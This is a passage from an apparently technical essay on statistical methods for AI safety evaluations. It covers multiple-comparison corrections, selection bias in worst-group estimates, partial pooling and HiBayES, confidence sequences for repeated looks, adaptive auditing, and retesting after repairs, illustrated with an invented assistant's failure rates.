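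The joint guarantee supports the stronger claim that readers can rely on any row in a table of ten bounds. If one group had 3 failures in 30 trials, its ordinary bound would be 24%, and the bound on the worst group's failure rate, which covers every group, would also rise to 24%. A developer who wanted to publish smaller bounds for the other nine groups, with 95% confidence that the whole table holds, would need to use the corrected 16% for each of them.

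A correction is also necessary when someone picks the most favourable of many results. Suppose the true failure rate is 3.5% in each of 20 groups, and the developer runs 100 trials in each. There is a 44% chance that at least one group has no failures and so gets an upper bound of 3.0%. If the developer cites that bound to justify launching the product for that group first, it will understate the risk.

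Syed and Yasaei measured the effect of such choices in a system that also searches for a favourable result. One version compared 59 candidate rules for silencing alarms. When it chose a rule by its observed failure rate alone, the failure rate on new alarms exceeded the 5% limit in 10 of 15 runs. When it required an ordinary 95% upper bound on the failure rate to be below the limit, 3 of the 14 runs that found a rule still exceeded it. With the Bonferroni correction, none of 14 runs did.

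Correcting for the 885 candidates compared in the main version raises the number of failure-free trials needed to show a rate below 5% from 59 to 191. When the system used one part of the data to choose the rule and another to certify it, it found a certifiable rule in only 1 of 15 runs, compared with 7 of 15 when it had 30 candidates. Using the first part of the data to choose the number of candidates as well raised this to 8 of 15, though Syed and Yasaei call the finding exploratory because they devised the procedure after seeing the poor result.

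### Listing the groups that exceed a limit

The developer often wants a list of the groups whose failure rate is too high. Suppose the developer of the invented assistant runs a new test with 100 sensitive requests in each of 20 languages, and wants to know which languages have a failure rate above 2%. For each language, the p-value is the chance of seeing at least the observed number of failures if the true rate were exactly 2%.

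| Failures in 100 trials | Number of languages | p-value | Methods that flag these languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 0.0002 | All |
| 8 | 1 | 0.0009 | All |
| 7 | 2 | 0.0041 | False-discovery control, no correction |
| 6 | 2 | 0.0155 | No correction |
| 4 or fewer | 14 | 0.14 or more | None |

Without a correction, the developer flags the six languages with p-values below 0.05. With the Bonferroni correction, the developer divides 0.05 by 20 and flags only the two languages with p-values below 0.0025. The developer can then say, with 95% confidence, that both have failure rates above 2%.

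Holm's method supports the same claim as Bonferroni's and never flags fewer groups. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Here it flags the same two languages as Bonferroni's. The languages with seven failures would have been flagged only if at least eight others had smaller p-values. Syed and Yasaei also compared the two methods, and using Holm's changed none of their verdicts about whether a rule could be certified.

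False-discovery control allows some mistakes on the list. In the Benjamini-Hochberg method, the developer sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is at most 0.05 × rank/20, and flags everything up to it. The fourth p-value, 0.0041, is below its threshold of 0.01, but the fifth and sixth are above theirs, so the list has four languages. If the tests are independent or positively related, the share of languages listed by mistake would average at most 5% over many repetitions. This is suitable for choosing which languages to investigate next, but it doesn't justify 95% confidence about any particular language on the list.

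All these methods limit false alarms, so they don't show that an unflagged group is safe. Under the Bonferroni correction, a language needs at least eight failures to be flagged, and a language with a true failure rate of 6%, three times the limit, would be flagged only 25% of the time. A stricter correction flags fewer languages, which makes the model look better. A developer who wants to claim that a language is safe needs an upper bound on its failure rate.

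Sutariya and Petersen use Holm's method and reduce the number of tests by comparing each subgroup with a complementary one instead of with every other subgroup. For 20 groups, this means 20 comparisons instead of 190. They also warn against choosing which groups to test after seeing the results, because the correction would count only the tests the analyst chose to run. In one of their examples, the accuracy of a skin cancer detection model differed significantly between groups, apparently because cancer was more common in some groups than in others. Similarly, a model could have a higher failure rate in one language because the test requests in that language were harder.

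### Why the worst group looks worse than it is

Suppose the model's true failure rate were exactly 2% in all 20 languages. Each language would have a 5.1% chance of five or more failures in 100 trials, and the chance of this happening in at least one language would be 1 − 0.949^20, or about 65%. On average, the highest observed rate among the 20 languages would be 5.0%, two and a half times the true rate. In 27% of such tests, at least one language would have six or more failures, and its two-sided 95% interval would lie entirely above 2%.

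An observed failure rate combines the true rate with luck. The group with the highest observed rate has usually had bad luck, so its observed rate tends to overstate its true rate. This is selection bias, also known as the winner's curse. Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026) note in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* that small groups are hard to estimate and easy to discover by chance.

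For groups of equal size, the bias makes the worst group's upper bound too high, if anything, so that bound is still valid. The lower bound fails, and a developer would use it to claim that a group's true failure rate is above the limit. Clinical researchers who look for the subgroup that a drug helps or harms most have developed corrections for this bias.

Guo and He (2021) start from a list of subgroups fixed in advance. They resample the data to estimate how much selection inflates the largest effect, then remove that bias, according to *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026). *Interpretable subgroup identification across survival and generalized-linear outcomes* (2026) repeated their simulations. Ordinary 95% lower bounds for the selected subgroup held only 86.6% to 91.8% of the time, compared with 95.2% to 97.2% for Guo and He's bounds and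 93.3% to 95.1% for a newer method's. When the selected subgroup really did differ from the others, Guo and He's estimate of its effect became too low, so the correction can also understate a real problem.

*Sharp Inference on Selected Subgroups in Observational Studies* (2021) extends the approach to data from outside randomised trials, with two resampling methods. One is better at detecting effects when there are few subgroups, and the other is more robust when there are many. Safety tests often have far fewer failures per group than these methods assume, so their accuracy on such tests would need checking. *Distilling heterogeneous treatment effects* (2025) points out that an analyst who reports every group doesn't need this kind of correction, because the bias comes from singling out the largest estimate.

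A fresh sample avoids the bias without any modelling. The developer picks the worst language from the first test, runs new trials in that language alone, and judges it only by those trials. With 300 new trials, the developer could treat the problem as confirmed if at least 11 fail. A language with a true failure rate of 2% would reach that number 4% of the time, and one with a true rate of 5% would reach it 89% of the time. This takes far fewer trials than repeating the whole test, but the developer must leave out the original 100 trials, because including them would bring the bias back. A developer who looks for bad groups while the test is still running also needs bounds that remain valid after repeated looks.

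### The worst subpopulation above a minimum size

So far the developer has had a list of groups, but Li, Namkoong and Xia worked without one in *Evaluating model performance under worst-case subpopulations*, a 2021 conference paper. They chose some attributes of the input, such as age, race or topic, and looked for the highest average failure rate in any subpopulation that those attributes could define and that makes up at least a share α of all inputs. Without a minimum size, the result would be useless because the group could be a single user for whom the model failed.

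The answer has a simple form. Line up all inputs by the failure rate expected from their attributes, take the worst share α, and average their rates. In the invented data set, if the stratum is the only attribute and the observed rates are taken as true, the worst 1% of requests are the adversarial ones, with a rate of 8%. The worst 5% consist of all the adversarial requests and some of the sensitive ones:

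(0.01 × 8% + 0.04 × 1%) / 0.05 = 2.4%

The failure rate is 1.7% for the worst 10% of requests and 0.17% for all requests. To allow for sampling error, the developer can put the joint Bonferroni bounds for the strata into the same formula, which gives an upper bound of 3.3% for the worst 10%.

The developer can also set a maximum acceptable failure rate and find the smallest size at which every subpopulation meets it. For a limit of 2%, that size is 7% of requests. Li and colleagues call this size a certificate of robustness. In their example of predicting blood thinner doses, they chose a minimum size of 5% because that was the share of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over.

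With many attributes, nobody knows the failure rate for each combination, so Li and colleagues split the test data in two. They use one half to train a model that predicts failure from the attributes, and average the highest predictions in the other half. Then they swap the halves and average the two results. They prove that the estimate approaches the right answer as the data grow, but the possible error is proportional to 1/α, so halving the minimum size α doubles the possible error.

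Rare failures make the first step difficult. The sensitive stratum had only five failures, too few for any model to learn which sensitive requests are dangerous. A model would probably predict a failure rate of about 1% for all of them, so the worst subpopulation would look no worse than the average. This error would make the assistant seem safer than it is. The method also can't find a group that the chosen attributes don't describe.

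Sutariya and Petersen credit Cherian and Candès (2024) with a later, more comprehensive method for certifying differences between subpopulations, but consider it too different from the usual way of evaluating models to be accessible to people in medical imaging. A developer who cares about only a few groups can avoid these difficulties by testing each one directly.

### Partial pooling, step by step

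The methods so far use only each group's own trials. Partial pooling also uses the other groups' trials, on the assumption that failure rates are likely to be similar across groups. In the test of 20 languages, for example, six languages had 9, 8, 7, 7, 6 and 6 failures in 100 trials each. The other 14 had 4, 4, 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0.

The developer can fit a beta-binomial model, this time with a separate failure rate for each language instead of each prompt, as follows:

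1. Calculate the average rate: 72 failures in 2,000 trials, or 3.6%.
2. Calculate the variance that chance alone would produce if every language had this rate: 0.036 × 0.964 / 100 = 0.000347.
3. Calculate the variance of the 20 observed rates, which is 0.000709, or 2.04 times as large. The languages therefore seem to differ by more than chance.
4. Set this ratio equal to the design effect, 1 + (n − 1) × ρ, with n = 100. This gives ρ = 0.0105, the correlation between trials in the same language.
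5. Calculate 1/ρ − 1 = 93.8. This is the weight of the prior in imaginary trials, of which 3.6%, or 3.38, are failures.
6. Add the imaginary trials to each language's real ones. For x failures in n trials, the pooled rate is (x + 3.38) / (n + 93.8).

When the languages' rates are more alike, ρ is smaller and the method adds more imaginary trials. If the observed rates had varied no more than expected by chance, ρ would have been zero and the method would have given every language the same estimated rate.

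Suppose the developer also has 10 trials in a twenty-first language, two of which failed. The table shows the pooled and unpooled results, with one-sided 95% upper limits.

| Language | Own rate | Own upper bound | Pooled rate | Pooled upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 failures in 100 | 9% | 15.2% | 6.4% | 9.5% |
| 0 failures in 100 | 0% | 3.0% | 1.7% | 3.5% |
| 2 failures in 10 | 20% | 50.7% | 5.2% | 9.2% |

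With 100 trials, a language's own data and the prior have about equal weight. With 10 trials, the prior has more than nine times the weight of the data, so the 20% rate shrinks almost to the average. Pooling raises the estimated rate for the language without failures, since 0 in 100 probably includes some good luck.

Pooling also reduces the selection bias. The language with nine failures was probably unlucky as well as worse than average, and pooling lowers its estimated rate to 6.4% without a separate correction for the developer singling it out. If the beta distribution correctly describes how failure rates vary across languages, the pooled estimate is right on average even for the language that looks worst.

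The pooled limits are slightly too narrow because steps 1 to 5 estimate the prior from the data and then treat it as known. This is called empirical Bayes. A fully hierarchical model gives the average and the spread between languages their own priors, so its limits include the uncertainty about both.

### HiBayES

The UK AI Security Institute has promoted such models for AI evaluations. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework and a software package for them. Test results are nested, with repeated attempts grouped by question, questions by benchmark, and benchmarks by domain, such as coding. HiBayES estimates all these levels in one model, and each estimate draws on data from related groups. Its main advertised advantage is that it works with small samples. Advanced agents are expensive to test, so evaluators may have fewer than 20 results per group.

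Luettgau and colleagues demonstrate HiBayES in three examples, the first two of which use the same data set. In the first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, with estimated accuracies of 47% and 84%. The simple average over all questions was much closer to the reasoning score, while the overall HiBayES estimate was midway between the two. The HiBayES estimate has a different target rate, one that gives both domains equal weight, although they present it as a correction. A developer would still have to decide whether that weighting fits its users.

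The second example compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks. HiBayES found the same differences as ordinary tests had. A 95% interval is always about four standard errors wide, which explains why the HiBayES intervals were wider than the standard errors, a difference that Luettgau and colleagues stress. Pooling changes almost nothing when groups are as large as these benchmarks. For one model on DS-1000, a set of 1,000 coding problems, the HiBayES interval ran from 47% to 53%, exactly what the ordinary formula gives for 500 correct answers.

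The third example is closer to the case that HiBayES is meant for. Four models each attempted the 165 tasks of GAIA, a benchmark for agents, about ten times at each setting. On most tasks, a model either passed every attempt or failed them all. A beta-binomial model predicted this pattern much better than a binomial model, which is good evidence for using it on agent tests. But none of the three examples compares pooled estimates from small samples with a known true rate, so they don't test the claim about small groups.

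Luettgau and colleagues also say that HiBayES needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because it estimates everything in a single model. This is reasonable for the selection bias if the model describes the groups well. But using a single model doesn't guarantee that all the intervals contain their true values at once. Among 20 intervals that each hold 95% of the probability, we should still expect one to miss.

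One of their rules is unsafe for small groups. They suggest that two models perform equally well if the narrower interval lies wholly inside the wider one. With a uniform prior and no pooling, a group with no failures in 10 trials has a 95% interval from 0% to 24%. The interval for a well-tested group with a 2% failure rate lies wholly inside that range, but ten trials can't show that the two groups are equally safe.

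### How much pooling helped on language model benchmarks

An earlier study, *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues, 2024), did compare pooled estimates with true values. It used four small language models of the time and question sets with between 40 and more than 200 topics, and treated each model's accuracy on all the questions in a topic as the true value. It then estimated these accuracies from a small sample, with as few as ten questions in the smallest topics, and repeated the sampling and estimation 1,000 times.

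They compared a topic's own average with a regression, which predicted accuracy from the topic's text, the model's confidence and the identity of the model. The empirical Bayes estimate combined the two:

pooled estimate = w × own average + (1 − w) × prediction, where w = A / (A + σ²)

Here σ² is the sampling variance of the topic's own average, and A measures how far the true accuracies tend to lie from the predictions. A small topic has a large σ², so its estimate depends mostly on the prediction. The beta-binomial example works the same way, except that it uses the overall average as the prediction for every language.

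On multiple-choice questions, the mean squared error of the pooled estimates was on average 30% lower than that of the topics' own averages, about the same reduction as 43% more questions would give. The 95% intervals were about 20% narrower. The median reduction in error was 19% when every topic had ten questions and 14% when every topic had 50. But on the text-generation tasks of BIG-bench, where most topics were large, the pooled estimates had 60% more error than the topics' own averages.

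These gains are averages over topics. Fogliato and colleagues warn that the intervals' 95% coverage is also guaranteed only on average across groups. If the intervals for 19 ordinary groups always contain the true failure rate and the interval for one dangerous group never does, average coverage is still 95%. They add that people who care about only some of the groups shouldn't minimise the average error.

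### When pooling hides a dangerous group

A safety team may care most about the group whose failure rate pooling estimates least accurately. Suppose the true failure rate in the twenty-first language is 20%, the rate observed in the ten trials. The pooled upper limit of 9.2% is then less than half the true rate. More trials correct this only slowly, since 20 failures in 100 would give a pooled rate of 12.1%, and 200 in 1,000 would give 18.6%. Even if all ten original trials had failed, the pooled upper limit would have been 18.6%. Under the beta distribution fitted to the other 20 languages, the probability of a rate of 20% or more is less than one in a million, so anyone relying on the model would attribute almost any evidence for such a rate to chance.

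The argument for pooling is that two failures in ten trials are weak evidence of a high failure rate. A language with the average rate of 3.6% would produce at least two failures in ten trials about 5% of the time, so among 20 such small groups, we would expect about one to look this bad by chance. A developer who believed every unpooled rate would spend much effort on groups that are no worse than average. The disagreement is about whether the small group resembles the others, which ten trials are too few to settle.

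In extreme cases, the developer can detect a poor fit by simulating new results from the fitted model and comparing them with the real ones. Ten failures in ten trials would practically never occur in such a simulation, so that result would show that the model doesn't fit. *Model-based metrics* (Miller, Gatys and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Apple on medical prediction, also compares how well pooled and separate models predict held-out data. It advises using each group's own results if no pooled model does well enough. But the simulation would produce two or more failures in ten trials almost 6% of the time, so comparing results with the simulation wouldn't catch a language with two failures. Model checks are weakest in small groups, where pooling has the most influence.

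The prior for the spread between groups needs its own check. In the first HiBayES example, this prior favours standard deviations below about 0.2 on the logit scale, where a rate p becomes ln(p/(1 − p)). That example had thousands of questions, which easily outweighed the prior. At a failure rate of 3.6%, however, a standard deviation of 0.1 on that scale is equivalent to about 2,900 imaginary trials per group, compared with the 93.8 estimated from the 20 languages. An analyst who used the same prior in a test of small groups could make them look nearly identical. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating from the prior before fitting the model, which would reveal the problem.

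Known characteristics of the groups, called covariates, can improve the pooling. If the twenty-first language has little text online, and other such languages average a 12% failure rate, the developer can pool its estimate towards their average instead of the average for all languages. With the same 93.8 imaginary trials, its pooled rate would be 12.8% instead of 5.2%. This works only if the developer knows which characteristics matter and has tested enough similar groups. In the study by Fogliato and colleagues, the text and the type of task added little to the predictions, and most of the improvement came from the model's identity and confidence.

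The simplest safeguard is to report pooled and unpooled figures together. If a language's own failure rate is 20% with an upper bound of 51%, and its pooled rate is 5.2% with an upper limit of 9.2%, readers can see that the lower figures come almost entirely from other languages. The pooled rates are better for ranking many groups or deciding which to examine first. To claim that the assistant is safe in one language, the developer should rely on that language's own upper bound, because calculating the pooled limit requires assuming much of what the claim is supposed to show. When the two disagree this much, the best response is to run more trials. In 50 new trials, the developer would expect about 10 failures if the true rate is 20% and about 2 if it is 3.6%.

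## Following the interval as testing grows

More trials usually narrow an interval, by an amount that depends on whether the new trials produce failures. The way the developer decides when to stop testing determines whether the interval keeps its 95% guarantee.

### Two rates of narrowing

If a model keeps failing at about the same rate p, the width of its interval shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of trials, because the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). Running ten times as many trials divides the width by about 3.2. If the model never fails, the upper bound is about 3/n, so running ten times as many trials divides the bound by ten.

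| Trials | Two-sided interval if 1% of trials fail | Width | One-sided upper bound if no trials fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03% to 5.45% | 5.42 points | 2.95% |
| 1,000 | 0.48% to 1.83% | 1.35 points | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.81% to 1.21% | 0.40 points | 0.030% |
| 100,000 | 0.94% to 1.06% | 0.12 points | 0.0030% |

Both patterns come from the same formula. For small p, the standard error is about √(p/n). When failures keep occurring, p stays roughly fixed, so the standard error shrinks as 1/√n. When no failures occur, the highest plausible rate falls as 3/n, and substituting that for p gives a standard error of (√3)/n.

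The faster rate lasts only until the first failure, so planning around it is risky. To have a 90% chance of completing 10,000 trials without a failure, and so reaching the bound of 0.030%, a model needs a true failure rate of about 0.001%, nearly thirty times lower than the bound.

### Why a bound can rise

After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound is 1.0%. If trial 301 fails, the bound rises to about 1.6%. Even if the model never fails again, the developer needs 473 trials in total to bring the bound back below 1%.

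The bound should behave this way because it is the highest failure rate at which so few failures would not be too surprising. At a true rate of 1.2%, 300 trials would pass without a failure only 2.7% of the time, so the first bound excludes 1.2%. At the same rate, however, 301 trials would produce at most one failure 12% of the time, so the developer can no longer exclude that rate.

The developer now has less reason to rule out rates between 1.0% and 1.6%, but the model has not become worse. The first bound was not necessarily wrong either, since both bounds are correct if the true rate is 0.5%.

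The developer needs 628 trials to bring the bound below 1% with two failures, and 773 with three. If the model fails occasionally, the bound falls slowly between failures and jumps at each one.

### When new strata arrive as fast as new trials

Adding trials to a test doesn't narrow the intervals for individual groups if all the new trials go to new groups. Suppose a test grows from ten languages to 100 in a year, with 30 trials in each language and no failures. The total grows from 300 trials to 3,000, but the bound for each language is still 9.5%. If all the bounds must hold at once, the Bonferroni-corrected bound for each language rises from 16% with ten languages to 22% with 100.

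The overall bound can also rise when a new stratum is added, even if every trial passes. With no failures in any stratum, the invented test had a bound of 0.27% on the overall failure rate. Suppose the assistant starts accepting images, image requests make up 5% of use, and the developer tests 30 of them without a failure. The failure rate on image requests could be as high as 9.5%, which would contribute 0.05 × 9.5% = 0.48% to the overall rate. The developer would need about 55 image trials without a failure to keep the overall bound from rising.

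### Looking at the results repeatedly

Suppose the developer checks the ordinary 95% upper bound after every trial and stops as soon as it falls below 1%. If the true rate is exactly 1%, any such claim is false. The bound can first fall below 1% at trial 299 with no failures, at trial 473 with one, at trial 628 with two or at trial 773 with three. The chance that the developer has made a false claim grows as follows:

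- by trial 299: 5.0%
- by trial 473: 7.6%
- by trial 628: 9.3%
- by trial 773: 10.7%

Each bound on its own has at most a 5% chance of being too low, but the developer gets several chances to succeed and reports only the one that worked. A developer who kept testing indefinitely would almost certainly make the false claim eventually.

Medical statisticians met this problem in clinical trials, where doctors want to stop as soon as one treatment is clearly better. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe analysed it in 1969. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives the chance of at least one false alarm when two treatments are equally good and researchers test for a difference at the 5% level at equally spaced times:

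| Number of looks | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

The chance rises slowly because successive looks share most of their data. Ten independent tests would give a false alarm 40% of the time.

Pocock's remedy is to use a stricter significance threshold at every look. The threshold must be 1.58% for five looks and 1.06% for ten to keep the overall chance of a false positive at 5%. He applied the five-look threshold to a comparison of two drug combinations for lymphoma. The final result would have been significant at 5% if the trial had been analyzed only once, but it missed the stricter threshold, so he called it "interesting but inconclusive".

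Pocock also surveyed the organisers of 40 cancer trials. Thirty-three had examined results while the trial was running, but 22 of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules had none. An AI developer with a live dashboard of test results is in the same position, except that the dashboard may update after every test instead of every few months.

### Spending the permitted error

Pocock's thresholds require the developer to fix the number of looks in advance. Error spending is more flexible. The developer starts with a total permitted error of 5% and decides beforehand how much of it to use at each stage of testing.

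For example, the developer could allocate 1% of error to a look after 1,000 trials, another 1% to a look after 2,000, and the remaining 3% to a look after 4,000. The zero-failure bound at each look is −ln(error)/n, so if no trial fails, the bounds are 0.46%, 0.23% and 0.088%. The chance that any of the three is too low is at most 1% + 1% + 3% = 5%. A single look after 4,000 trials would give a bound of 0.075%, so the two early looks make the final bound about 17% higher. More exact calculations reduce this increase by accounting for the data that successive looks share.

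The schedule doesn't need an end. The developer can allot 2.5% after 1,000 trials, 1.25% after 2,000, 0.625% after 4,000, and so on, and the total never exceeds 5%.

Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, extend this idea to every trial. One of their methods divides testing into periods, each longer than the last by a fixed factor, and gives each period a share of the error. It then sets a limit that covers every trial within a period, so the developer can look at the results at any time.

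### Building a confidence sequence for a failure rate

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each trial, with at least a 95% probability that all of them contain the true rate. An ordinary interval is guaranteed at least a 95% chance of containing the true rate only when the number of trials is chosen in advance. Howard and colleagues show that the confidence sequence's stronger guarantee is equivalent to 95% coverage whenever the developer stops, for whatever reason.

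*Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) explains confidence sequences as a series of bets. For each candidate failure rate p, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets against p at odds that would be fair if p were the true rate. If the gambler makes a lot of money, p is probably wrong, so the developer excludes it from the interval.

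For a failure rate, the bets can work like this:

1. Before each trial, the gambler predicts the chance of failure. After x failures in n trials, a simple prediction is g = (x + 1)/(n + 2).
2. If the next trial fails, the gambler's money is multiplied by g/p. If it passes, the multiplier is (1 − g)/(1 − p).
3. If the gambler's money against p ever reaches 20 units, the developer excludes p.

If p is the true rate, the average multiplier is

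p × g/p + (1 − p) × (1 − g)/(1 − p) = g + (1 − g) = 1

so the gambler cannot expect to gain or lose. Ville's inequality, proved in the 1930s, says that in a fair game of this kind, a gambler who starts with 1 unit and cannot go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units. The developer therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever excluding the true rate.

Multiplying all the bets together gives a short formula for the gambler's money after n trials with x failures:

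1 / ((n + 1) × P(X = x))

where P(X = x) is the binomial probability of x failures at rate p. The interval after n trials contains every rate for which

(n + 1) × P(X = x) > 0.05

Robbins published this sequence in 1970, and Lai proved in 1976 that it always produces an interval, according to *Implementing Monte Carlo Tests with P-value Buckets* (2017).

### How much wider it is

The table compares this sequence with ordinary two-sided Clopper-Pearson intervals on the invented data. The last column shows a variation for developers who expect few or no failures. The gambler bets half the starting money that the model never fails, and bets the other half as before. The first half grows with every pass and is lost at the first failure. An average of fair bets is also fair, so the guarantee still holds.

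| Stratum | Ordinary interval | Robbins's sequence | Half the money on no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday, 0 in 1,000 | 0% to 0.37% | 0% to 0.99% | 0% to 0.37% |
| Sensitive, 5 in 500 | 0.33% to 2.32% | 0.09% to 3.79% | 0.08% to 3.97% |
| Adversarial, 40 in 500 | 5.8% to 10.7% | 4.3% to 13.1% | 4.2% to 13.4% |

In the two strata with failures, Robbins's sequence is almost twice as wide as the ordinary interval. In the everyday stratum it is 2.7 times as wide, because the simple prediction g gives too much weight to high failure rates early on. The variation corrects this for a stratum without failures and adds little width elsewhere.

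Howard and colleagues report a similar increase in width, with one of their sequences staying within twice the width of an ordinary interval as the number of observations grows by a factor of 100,000. They also show that a sequence that is narrower around 300 trials must be wider at some other point, so developers must choose where to be precise. They recommend tuning the sequence for the numbers of trials that matter most, and choosing a lower number when in doubt.

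Some confidence sequences are much too wide for rare failures. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a Hoeffding-type formula to decide when to stop sampling a model's answers to a prompt. After 1,000 answers, the interval extends 5.5 percentage points above the observed rate, even if no answer contained a hallucination. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 32,000 answers with no hallucinations.

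*On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) explains that Hoeffding's interval is too wide at low failure rates because it assumes the largest possible variance, 1/4, which occurs at a failure rate of 50%. At a rate of 1%, the true variance is about 25 times smaller. Betting methods avoid this problem by adapting to the variance in the data.

If all the intervals in a confidence sequence contain the true rate, the rate must lie below the lowest upper bound reported so far. The developer could therefore keep that bound and ignore later rises, which ordinary bounds do not allow. For example, with half the money bet on no failures, 300 clean trials give an upper bound of 1.2%, and a failure on trial 301 raises it to 3.9%. The developer could keep reporting 1.2% with a valid 95% guarantee.

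That would be unwise, because the bound would stay at 1.2% no matter how many failures followed. Pace and Salvan (2020), in *Likelihood, Replicability and Robbins' Confidence Sequences*, reject the practice because later intervals may not overlap with earlier ones, so that no rate lies in all of them. A safety report should give the current interval.

Researchers have started using confidence sequences in tests of language models. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses earlier results to choose which benchmark questions to ask next, and lets the evaluator stop once the estimate is precise enough. *CELEUS* (2026) also chooses test items as results come in. It divides the permitted error between two inferences, one from the graded items to the full pool and one from that pool to the wider population.

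### The Bayesian reply

Many Bayesians think it is a mistake to correct for repeated looks at the data. Suppose two developers each run 473 trials and see one failure. One planned 473 trials from the start, while the other checked after every trial and stopped when the bound fell below 1%. In their view, the two developers have the same evidence about their models and should draw the same conclusions.

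In a Bayesian analysis, two developers who start with the same prior get the same posterior, because the posterior depends on the data only through the likelihood, p^x × (1 − p)^(n − x), which does not include the reason for stopping. If every rate from 0% to 100% was equally plausible beforehand, both developers assign a 4.9% probability to a failure rate above 1%. Anscombe (1963), in *Sequential Medical Trials*, argued that statisticians should interpret medical experiments by this likelihood principle instead of by how often a procedure would go wrong over many repetitions.

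The reply is correct if the true failure rates of the models under test vary as the prior describes. In that case, at least 95% of the models that a developer passes at 95% probability will have rates below the limit, whatever the stopping rule.

But this guarantee is an average over the prior, and it doesn't determine how often the procedure fails at a particular true rate. Suppose a developer tests many models whose true failure rates are all exactly 1%, and passes a model once the posterior probability that its rate is below 1% reaches 95%. About 11% of the models will pass within 773 trials, all of them wrongly, since none has a rate below 1%. A regulator who does not trust the developer's prior has good reason to care about these false passes.

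Robbins's sequence gives both sides much of what they want. Pace and Salvan point out that it depends on the data only through the likelihood, so nobody needs to know why the developer stopped, and it still has guaranteed coverage. The term 1/(n + 1) in its formula is the average probability of the observed count over a uniform prior. The sequence excludes a rate only if the probability of the observed count at that rate is at most 1/20 of this average. A poor prior makes the interval wider but does not invalidate it. However, the interval is wider than the credible interval from the same prior.

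### Testers who steer towards weak spots

A tester who sees a failure usually tries similar requests next, so the resulting failure rate is a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary use. If the developer of the invented assistant finds a failure about insulin doses and then runs 50 more requests about insulin, the observed rate for the sensitive stratum will mostly reflect how the assistant handles insulin requests.

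Moving trials between strata is less of a problem. The developer can give the adversarial stratum more trials after a bad result, as long as the requests within each stratum remain random draws and each stratum has its own confidence sequence. The intervals then stay valid no matter when the developer switches from one stratum to another.

Testers who choose their targets freely need to test a different claim. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) tests the claim that a model performs acceptably in every subgroup above a minimum size, such as 5% of inputs. At each step, the auditor picks any such subgroup, draws a random input from it and bets that the model will do badly.

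Suppose the developer claims that no group making up at least 5% of requests has a failure rate above 2%, and an auditor bets that the rate in the chosen group is 10%. Each failure multiplies the auditor's money by 0.10/0.02 = 5, and each pass multiplies it by 0.90/0.98, or about 0.92. If the claim is true, the auditor cannot expect a profit from any choice of groups, so the chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting amount is at most 5%. Three failures in 24 trials are enough to reject the claim, even if the auditor changes groups after every result.

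The argument requires random draws from groups of at least the minimum size. A prompt the auditor writes to trick the model is not a random draw from any group that makes up 5% of requests. If the model fails on that prompt, the auditor learns that the model can fail but cannot count the failure as a winning bet against this claim.

Zhou and colleagues tried the method on a language model that extracts information about patients' circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. The model agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across the 28 categories. An automated auditor that was not given the categories learned to concentrate on the ones where the model did badly. In another experiment, with simulated weaknesses in answering chemistry questions, an auditor that was told the weak spot in advance needed only 15 to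 25 trials to prove that it existed.

An audit that finds no weak spot is harder to interpret, so Zhou and colleagues test a second claim, that the auditor's strategy will find a failing subgroup within a budget of m trials. They prove that no valid test can do better than chance at rejecting this claim before trial m, because an auditor who has found nothing so far may still succeed. The auditor can therefore fail a model early, but can't properly pass it before trial m.

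Even a completed audit shows only that this auditor's strategy did not find a problem. In the simulations, auditors who followed a fixed sampling plan often passed models that had a real weak spot. Zhou and colleagues prove that, for a pass to support the wider claim that no weak spot exists, the auditor must be able to eventually find any weak spot and have a large enough budget. Developers will rarely be able to show that a human red team meets these conditions.

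### Testing again after a repair

When developers find failures, they usually repair the model and test it again. The repaired model may have a different failure rate. Suppose the developer trains the invented assistant on the five sensitive requests it failed, runs the same 500 requests again and sees no failures. The developer cannot use this result to claim the zero-failure bound for 500 trials, which is 0.60%.

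A model that had memorised good answers to those five requests would pass the same test and still fail about 1% of new requests. Its chance of getting through 500 new requests without a failure would be less than 1%. The old requests are useful for checking that the repair fixed the intended failures and did not cause others on similar requests, but estimating the failure rate after the repair requires new ones.

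Deleting the five failures and keeping the 495 passes is no better, because those passes came from the old model and retraining can change the model's answer to any request.

Some earlier trials can still count:

- If the repair cannot affect a stratum, that stratum's old trials remain valid. For instance, a filter that runs only on image requests cannot change the answers to text requests.
- If the repair is a filter that blocks bad responses, the developer can apply it to stored responses and count what gets through. This is fair only for responses that the developer did not use to design the filter.
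- If the repair can remove failures but never add them, the old upper bound still holds. For the sensitive stratum this is 2.1%, with all five failures included.

The last condition is hard to establish for a retrained model. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) offers a partial check with a sequential test that compares a model's outputs with those of an earlier version. The test limits false alarms and will detect a difference given enough outputs. But the two versions may still differ if it has detected nothing after a few hundred outputs, so that result alone does not justify pooling their trials.

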